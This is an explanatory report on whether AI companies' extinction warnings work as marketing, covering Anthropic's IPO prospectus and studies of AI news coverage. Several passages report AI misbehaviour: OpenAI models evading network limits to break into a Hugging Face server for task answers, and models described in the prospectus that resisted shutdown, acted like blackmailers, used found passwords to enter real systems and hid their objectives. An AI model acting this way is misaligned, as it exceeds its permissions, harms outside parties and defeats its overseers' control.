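President Trump took the opposite view. On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). In another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster". He compared the fears with warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed, as AFP reported in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Two weeks later he held a press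 briefing at the White House with AI executives, including Amodei.

Trump and the industry's critics on the left both rejected the warnings, but Trump thought people spread such fears to hold AI back, while the critics thought the fears helped the companies sell it.

### The argument step by step

Critics call this "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His targets were critics who accept a company's exaggerated claims about its technology but present them as a danger instead of a benefit. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook had supported the company's sales pitch, since advertisements that could swing an election could presumably also sell products.

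Facebook did not issue those warnings. Later writers extended the idea to companies that raise the alarm about their own products. Brian Merchant made this case against OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times, writing that the company was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". In its full form, the argument has four steps:

1. Investors and customers will pay more for AI if they think it is more powerful.
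2. People who hear that a technology could kill everyone will infer that it is extraordinarily powerful.
3. Warnings of extinction therefore help AI companies to raise money and sell products.
4. The companies know this, and they issue or encourage the warnings for that reason.

The third step is about the effect of the warnings, and the fourth is about their motive. Critics often combine the two, but some accept only the third. Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He also accepts that the risks may be real. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, an essay first published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Jacobin summarizes the essay less generously, saying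 that insiders who give such warnings "mean that their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment".

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx comes closest to the fourth step. The headline of Marx's essay *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) ends "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the subheading says that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. The news site Zeteo paired the essay with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the threat was real.

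### Whether the warnings help sales

The critics' main evidence is timing. Seventeen days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", his essay on AI's dangers, Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. Carpenter (2026) noted in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity* that Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October, seven weeks after Coxon resigned. Seymour adds that apocalyptic claims have not hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion.

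These dates are weak evidence that the essay led to the investment. Investors rarely agree to invest $30 billion within 17 days, so they were probably negotiating before the essay came out. Anthropic also warns about AI so often, as The New Republic itself complains, that almost any funding round would closely follow a warning. The valuation shows that investors were willing to buy despite the warnings, but not that they paid more because of them. Axios calls these "the fastest-growing companies in human history", and such growth would attract investors anyway.

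The argument is more plausible for investors than for customers. An investor in Anthropic is paying for what its models may be able to do in ten years, and Hubinger's warning was about those future models, while a customer who wants help with email is paying for the current ones. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails, but by Hubinger's account, no AI now on sale is able to wipe out civilisation.

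Companies also leave the warnings out of their advertising. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Mother Jones (2026) described campaigns that borrow the look of independent films to make AI seem "cozy and helpful, not predatory and dystopic". If fear sold subscriptions, at least one company would probably have used it in its commercials. Serazio reasonably answers that the warnings establish AI's power while the commercials make people comfortable with it. But this makes the sales-pitch theory hard to test, since both frightening and reassuring messages then count in its favour.

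Companies can also advertise the power of AI without mentioning danger. Altman, Son and Ellison did so in their opening remarks at the Stargate launch. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has prospered under its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in October that AI doomers "ought to stop working on" the technology, according to a Fortune headline. These cases show that companies do not need warnings to raise money. Warnings might still help a company like Anthropic, whose reputation for caution sets it apart from its rivals.

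Hubinger's reply put that reputation at some risk. A business that chooses Anthropic because it takes safety seriously will not be reassured when Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Some customers may have admired his candour, but a marketing department would have advised him not to say this.

The warnings also carry political risks. Cruz and Sanders could both vote for laws that restrict the companies, and a pause would cost the companies far more than a few days of publicity could earn. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, described executives who thought friendlier messages could solve the problem of public hostility. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, suggested that talk of AI's world-changing power may have made the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,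 more aggressive when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. OpenAI got the contract instead.

Extinction warnings are not the only cause of the hostility. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, months before Coxon's post. Some critics also think the companies want political attention. In the version Axios reports, OpenAI and Anthropic invite regulation because only large, established firms could afford to comply. This might be true of licences and audits, but it does not explain why a company would want a pause, which would stop the largest firms first.

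Warnings probably help companies with some investors and hurt them with many voters, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Whether sales are the purpose

The fourth step is hard to apply to Coxon. Anthropic's employees forfeit their shares if they leave within six months, and he left after four. Someone who wanted to profit from the warning would have stayed two more months before posting it. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

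He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear of AI raised the whole industry's value. That would be an indirect way to make money, since his post accused OpenAI by name of irresponsibility and encouraged politicians to restrict it. Giving up some of his shares is stronger evidence of sincerity than keeping the rest is of a hidden motive. Other people who resigned over safety had usually worked for years and had presumably kept their shares, as Axios points out, so outsiders can infer less from their departures.

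Many people who have given similar warnings never worked for these companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, mentions a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 5%. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. Researchers may still gain attention and grants from a frightening subject, but they have much less money at stake than Amodei or Altman.

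The fears are also older than the products. Seymour traces the theory of a misaligned superintelligence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had no AI to sell, and notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI had no product then and its donors could not expect a profit, but it needed their money. Musk, one of the largest donors, was already warning that AI could "render humanity extinct". The warnings may therefore have helped with fundraising from the start. Advertising cannot explain where the idea came from, but it could explain why executives repeat it so often now.

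Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and speak more strongly in private. If so, the companies are doing the opposite of what the fourth step predicts. Marks's remark about senior employees supports this claim. So does the reporting by Axios, whose reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But employees who talk to reporters are still talking to the press, so conversations that no reporter was meant to hear would be more informative.

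Seymour thinks people at these companies sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does. That belief is easy to keep because it justifies their jobs, their salaries and enormous investment. Recruitment could strengthen the effect. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to choose the most worried company, and those who think nobody should build it will not apply. The people who do join are likely to warn sincerely about AI and keep building it.

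A company could then benefit from the warnings without planning them, just by tolerating them. Many employers would instead discipline a manager who said in public that their industry might kill everyone. Seymour goes further, calling Hubinger's statement "officially sanctioned, even approved". Hubinger was still at Anthropic a week later, which shows the company tolerated his post, but he gave the 10% as his own estimate.

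### What the motive says about the danger

Even proving the fourth step would not settle whether AI is dangerous. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. This is why Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of the industry, call it "dangerously inadequate" in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* to dismiss AI as hype and the warnings as advertising. They want critics to focus on how AI is already affecting jobs and politics.

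Others on the left take the warnings more literally. Eight days before it published Seymour, Jacobin ran the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk from AI as real and proposes to reduce it by taking on the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the position stated in its title. Cal Newport, who had been sceptical about Claude Mythos Preview in April, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Hubinger's reply shocked him more than Coxon's resignation did.

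Seymour knows he needs a separate argument against the danger. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it cannot acquire a malicious one. His main example is an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual restrictions removed. After working out that a server at the company Hugging Face held the answers to their tasks, the models got round the limits on their network access and broke in. "The models did what they were instructed to do," Seymour writes. "Nothing went rogue."

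Seymour's example weakens his argument. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a set of tasks, and they did so by breaking into another company, even though OpenAI had restricted their access to prevent this. They did not need malice or an inner life to do it. A thermostat has no desires either and can still overheat a house if someone sets it badly, but it cannot look for a way around the person who tries to switch it off. Seymour's criticism of OpenAI for careless controls is stronger, although Coxon was also complaining about carelessness under competitive pressure.

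### Evidence that would decide the matter

There should soon be better evidence of how the warnings affect investors. A private company's value is visible only when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year, so nobody can separate the effect of one warning from everything else that happened in between. Once Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly traded, their share prices will change every few seconds, and economists can check how they move in the hours after a prominent warning, compared with those of other technology companies. The best cases would be warnings like Coxon's that contain no news about what the models can do. If the shares usually rise, the third step is probably right, at least for investors. If they usually fall, the warnings are bad advertising to investors, even if they were intended as advertising.

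An experiment could test the same step sooner. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of an AI company and ask each what the company is worth. One group would read only the description, a second would also read a warning of extinction, and a third would instead read an equally strong claim about AI's power that mentions no danger. If both additions raised the valuation by the same amount, the increase would come from the impression of power, and fear would add nothing.

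The motive is harder to establish because it depends on what executives say in private. Internal emails, marketing plans and drafts of speeches would help, and a lawsuit or a congressional investigation could make the companies hand them over. Evidence that executives planned to time a warning for a funding round, or that they privately thought the danger was negligible, would support the fourth step. Private estimates of the danger as high as Hubinger's would count strongly against it.

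Outsiders can also judge the companies by how they respond to proposed limits such as Sanders's bill. A company that believes its own warnings should support at least some binding limits on itself, including ones that cost it revenue. Opposing that bill alone would prove little, since a sincere executive might think it badly designed or fear that China would ignore it. But a company that warned of extinction for years and fought every proposed limit would be behaving as the critics predict.

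## Anthropic's prospectus: the mission and extinction in a legal document

On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". AI executives had given such warnings in essays and interviews for years, but this one was in a document that investors could sue over. Less than four weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares, a record for an IPO.

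### Why lawyers list so many risks

Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the modern prospectus developed as a correction to the railway manias of the nineteenth century, by warning investors how they could lose their money.

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that run the sale can be liable too, unless they show they checked the text with reasonable care.

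Lawyers therefore have good reason to include too much. Listing risks that never happen does a company little harm, but if it leaves out one that does happen, it may owe investors money. Specific warnings also help a company defend a hopeful forecast that turns out to be wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. So listing a danger in a prospectus is weak evidence that management thinks it likely.

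American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as merely possible when it had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers were careful about this and wrote, in these or very similar words, that people "have been and may in the future again be" able to get around the company's safeguards. Readers can learn from the tense of the warning that somebody already has.

Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that warnings had so far not hurt Anthropic and had helped it stand out as the cautious laboratory. It wrote that in a prospectus, "the candor that has been free is about to acquire a price." Strong wording might frighten investors, but mild wording would be awkward for a company whose head of alignment science had just put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%.

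### The mission, from launch to filing

Anthropic launched in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. It called itself an AI safety and research company working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and the web page announcing its prospectus still carried that description (Anthropic, 2026). It said the large models of 2021 were unpredictable, unreliable and opaque. It planned to concentrate on research and expected commercial opportunities later.

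According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its certificate of incorporation commits the company to the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This describes a way of behaving, whereas OpenAI's mission is to ensure a result, that AGI benefits everyone. The word "responsible" conveys some of what "safely" conveyed in OpenAI's tax returns until 2024. Anthropic's stated purpose doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so the company doesn't need to define either.

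Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. The law does not require it to put that purpose first. In a company of this size, only shareholders who together own at least $2 million of its stock can sue over how it balances these interests, though a member of the public could sue over harm Claude caused them.

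In practice, the mission depends on who controls the board. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. On most other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, summed up the arrangement for investors as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body rather than a safety body. New shareholders could not force Anthropic to abandon its mission or to take it more seriously.

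The securities rules also changed how Anthropic announced the offering, because they limit what a company may say about itself outside the prospectus while it prepares to sell shares. When Anthropic (2026) disclosed in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it cited the rule that allowed the notice and gave almost no other information. The October announcement includes the stock symbol and the banks' addresses but does not quote an executive. The only statement of purpose is in the website's standard footer, where Anthropic promises to "put safety at the frontier".

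The prospectus opens with the benefits. Anthropic ranks AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It says that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. It expects AI to affect the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Most of these hopes also appear in Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", but the essay's hope of a 95% fall in cancer is not among them.

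### Ninety pages of risk

The risk section takes up more than 90 pages, about a third of the document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, had the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words. Quantum computers aren't expected to end civilisation, so much of the gap between Anthropic and Meta probably comes from lawyers writing longer risk sections than they did in 2012.

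In the passage that made headlines, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others about "sufficiently advanced AI systems". Without appropriate safeguards, such systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

Anthropic is reporting a concern here, not stating a belief. The concern is about advanced AI systems in general, not Claude, and the danger depends on somebody failing to take precautions. The passage gives no probability, although *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. ABC News left out these qualifications in the line under its headline, which states that Anthropic "says its products could pose" an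 existential risk.

On 10 September, Semafor's business writers tried to guess the wording in advance. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), they called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor", wondered how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would handle it, and drafted a satirical version. The actual filing, which has Wilson Sonsini's name on its cover, does address the subject, but its sentence does not say that "we" might cause anything.

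Other parts of the section are more definite because they describe past events. AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. During tests of their hacking skills, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. An investor can learn more from these incidents than from the sentence about humanity, because they show how existing models act when controls are too weak.

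Anthropic also acknowledged that its business could work against its safety efforts. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In a passage quoted in Carpenter's *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026), the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened.

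The acceleration would come from Claude, which writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Yet Mowshowitz found that the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Coxon had accused the company of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and in the prospectus Anthropic described much the same process to investors as both a necessity and a risk.

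Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it might not be able to get insurance against a catastrophic AI incident, because the harm could exceed what any one insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

### Safety as a business risk

The section also describes the political consequences of Anthropic's safety positions. In February, after Anthropic refused the military's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers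 might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Amodei's personal reputation among the risks.

Chakravorti also found a warning from Anthropic that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If a model caused a disaster, a victim's lawyer could cite Amodei's essays or Hubinger's post as proof that the company had known of the danger.

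This weakens the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch, because Anthropic included them when the law required it to list what could harm its business. It does not refute the argument, since a section of 69,800 words is long enough to include very small risks, and a practice can carry legal risks and still be profitable. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that Anthropic's caution hurts its business, because the government was a customer and acted in response.

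### Candid, evasive or written for the wrong readers

Mills called the document "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. She thought Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing of this kind.

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite reaction. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thought the company wanted the prestige of a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He accused it of "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and of downplaying its own willingness to bear real costs for safety.

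Mills and Mowshowitz judged the document by different standards. Mills compared it with other prospectuses, which do not usually mention the fate of humanity. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and by that standard it is timid. "Concerns have been raised" is a weak summary of the views of a chief executive who puts the risk of disaster at 10% to 25%. A buyer might well want to know that estimate, even though a lawyer could object that nobody can verify it and that including it would invite lawsuits.

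Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Mowshowitz looked for commitments in the prospectus, and by his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That condition is consistent with fearing a less careful competitor, but it also means shareholders need not worry that Anthropic will give up its lead by slowing down alone.

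Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected instead that the prospectus treats job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as things that might cost Anthropic money. He found one passing reference to people relying too much on AI and none to workers losing their skills because of it. Carpenter quotes a good example of a risk described as a threat to the business. Anthropic warns that a flaw in one version of Claude could pass to the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect. It says that if it cannot manage this and similar risks, its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected".

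A prospectus is supposed to do this, since the law requires it for the benefit of people buying shares. Chakravorti accepts that but proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, and he thinks Anthropic's reports describe its efforts rather than the results. The new statement would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

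His proposal is stronger than his examples, which come from a register of 103 AI risks that he created with Oxfam. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text. None of these cases involved Claude, so Anthropic could truthfully leave them out of a statement about its own products. A useful statement would need evidence of how Claude has affected people, which Anthropic is in the best position to collect but has little reason to publish.

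Some readers were tired of the subject. After Reuters reported on 29 September that Anthropic planned to include the warning, the blogger Reece (2026) responded with "Yawn." He thought the risk to humanity was 0% and was "so burned out on the extreme rhetoric", though he wanted companies to be careful about smaller problems.

### The sale

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but raised the price to $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share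 indexes hit seven-month lows.

The sale is weak evidence on whether warnings of extinction attract investors, because the prospectus also contained a great deal of financial news, and an update on 2 November added more. Excerpts in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) put revenue at $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. The net loss of $104 billion was mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value. Investors had also known about the existential warning for weeks. The sale does show that a warning worded this way did not stop people from buying shares in a fast-growing company.

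Investors and analysts may not have considered the mission or the risk of extinction at all. Those quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) argued about growth, margins and customers. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures based the case against the shares on $637 billion of computing commitments, non-cancellable contracts and customers' freedom to leave. Fried added that five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue. Kedrosky picked out five things that other readers had missed or mispriced, under headings about cash, growth and control.

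Buyers had more reason to study the prospectus's warnings about smaller catastrophes and insurance than the one about extinction. If AI killed everyone, shares in every company would be worthless, so investors couldn't avoid the loss by investing elsewhere. But if people traced a cyberattack or an outbreak to Claude, lawsuits and regulation could ruin Anthropic while leaving most other companies intact, and the warning about insurance suggests that shareholders would bear much of the cost.

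The company's pitch to investors was more cheerful. In the video for its roadshow, the series of presentations before an IPO, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that Anthropic had to manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

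OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It announced in June that it had confidentially filed a draft, CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A company can keep such a draft private until 15 days before its roadshow. In September, OpenAI ruled out an IPO in 2026 and said it was prioritizing safety. Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

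Money may also have been a reason for the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. When OpenAI publishes its risk factors, its lawyers will have to decide whether and how to include its 2023 warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

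SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Some of the warnings in its prospectus about xAI's chatbot, Grok, concern more immediate harms. SpaceX told investors that features such as a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice carried heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation, sexual images of people who had not consented, and possible lawsuits. Hanna and Bender accuse the industry of neglecting such present harms, which appear in the prospectus because they could cost SpaceX money.

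If Mills is right that no earlier company went as far as Anthropic, SpaceX's prospectus said less about human extinction than Anthropic's did, even though Musk had been warning about it since before Anthropic existed. Investors in the two companies now share some risks because Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

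## What studies of news coverage have found

Researchers study how journalists usually treat AI companies by coding many articles according to fixed rules and counting what the articles contain. This method, called content analysis, can show patterns that a few stories about a launch or a resignation would miss. Some of these studies conclude that the news follows the industry's lead and others find it cautious, but both can be true because the studies counted different things.

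### Who starts the story and who gets quoted

The best-known evidence that companies lead the coverage is a 2018 University of Oxford study of eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Writers rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem they were describing. In the study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage "frequently amplifies self-interested assertions of AI's value and potential".

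The study also produced an often repeated figure of 33%, but accounts differ on what it measures. According to the press release, a third of the articles were based on industry sources. In later work, the researchers wrote that 33% of the "unique sources" came from industry and 17% from academia. The second version is more likely to be right because the researchers did the counting. But it reveals less about what readers saw, because if each source counts only once, an executive who appeared in 50 articles has the same weight as a professor who appeared in one.

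The Oxford group then studied news coverage of AI academics. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues searched 34 British and 80 American outlets, from 1980 to September 2019, for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars with university email addresses in each country. The 16% of scholars with ties to companies received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the scholars in each country had no news mentions. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a scholar's academic citations and news mentions.

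Many of the professors who appeared in AI stories also worked for, or with, the industry. A job at a company such as Google did not necessarily make them famous. Companies recruit prominent researchers, so the fame may have come first, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers interviewed British technology journalists to find out why. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. One estimated that an email mentioning AI arrived at least once a day. Reporters short of time return to people who give usable quotes quickly, and some take quotes from press releases or other outlets. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material others had gathered as "basically bridging the line with stealing". This reuse of material helps explain why Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" spread so quickly.

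Industry voices were even more prominent in a later study of the New York Times. Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm that works on the politics of technology, analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024. Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* reports that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology and 6% in civil society organisations. Of everyone mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society organisations.

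*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) also includes a close reading of quotations. For example, the Times called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but called people from the industry simply "AI experts". One article named its industry experts but attributed warnings about lost jobs and disinformation to unnamed "civil society groups and academics".

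Barakat's article does not give the number of stories or speakers behind these percentages. They also do not show a rise from the British 33%, because that study covered another country and six outlets, and counted each source only once. There is no obviously correct share for industry, since a story about a company's new model ought to quote the company, and reporters also quote executives to challenge them. The 6% for civil society is harder to defend, because these groups often represent the people a product affects.

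Journalists may have relied less on executives before they started calling the technology AI. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, reports that earlier stories about "automation" drew on government officials and administrators, whom tech executives replaced once the subject became "AI". It traces hype partly to journalism's own norms and partly to the promises of the "techno-elite". News organisations also use the AI label for their own benefit. The Associated Press, for example, rebranded its existing automation projects as AI.

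### The tone of three American newspapers

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, measured whether articles about AI were favourable, which counting sources does not show. They took all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, which included risks and failures as well as expense. The coders' agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

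| Articles | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 17.3% | 45.7% | 208 |
| Washington Post | 50.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 48 |
| New York Times | 43.3% | 18.3% | 38.3% | 60 |
| Wall Street Journal | 27.0% | 15.0% | 58.0% | 100 |
| Cite only people invested in the product | 21.2% | 7.7% | 71.2% | 52 |
| Cite invested people and others | 32.2% | 21.7% | 46.1% | 115 |
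| Cite only others, or nobody | 70.7% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 41 |

The overall lean towards benefits comes from the Wall Street Journal, a business paper that published nearly half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

Whether an article emphasised benefits depended more on its sources than on the newspaper that published it. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such people. People with a stake included university researchers who were developing the product, so quoting a professor did not guarantee an independent view.

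The subject of the article, rather than the developers' quotes, probably explains part of this gap in tone. A reporter who quotes only developers is often writing about a new product, while one who quotes none of them may be writing about a wrongful arrest. Some journalists also added their own objections, which is why costs still dominated in about a fifth of the articles that cited only invested people. This happened in 38% of such articles in the New York Times and 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

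The study found little hype in any of the three newspapers. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had fallen short, and the complaints were more common than the promises. The few grand promises usually took up only a sentence or two and were connected to industry figures with a stake in the product. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five mentioned the fear of mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms AGI and superintelligence hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic.

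A cautious tone does not guarantee accuracy, however. On 29 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was "time to reset expectations" for AI. Articles could describe the limits of AI in 2022 correctly and still leave readers badly prepared for 2023.

### Presenting AI as inevitable

Journalists can doubt a company's promises and still accept its view of the future. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen found this pattern in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. Their study, published in Digital Journalism, covers June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement.

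The three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, a pattern Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability", according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The newspapers described a struggle among governments, corporations, experts and citizens, and all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers call this kind of coverage "mediated technological drama", in which journalists take part in the story as well as narrate it.

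Magalhães said the finding "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook". In his view, they served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and they should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to how companies are introducing it. Emilio Barkett criticized Altman's and Amodei's essays on similar grounds.

A count of positive and negative articles would miss this problem, because an alarming story can make AI seem as unstoppable as an enthusiastic one. But whether Magalhães's criticism is fair depends on what the journalists wrote. It is reasonable for a reporter to expect AI development to continue because rich companies and several governments want it to, but misleading to leave out the people trying to stop or redirect the technology. The university's summary does not show how often reporters did this.

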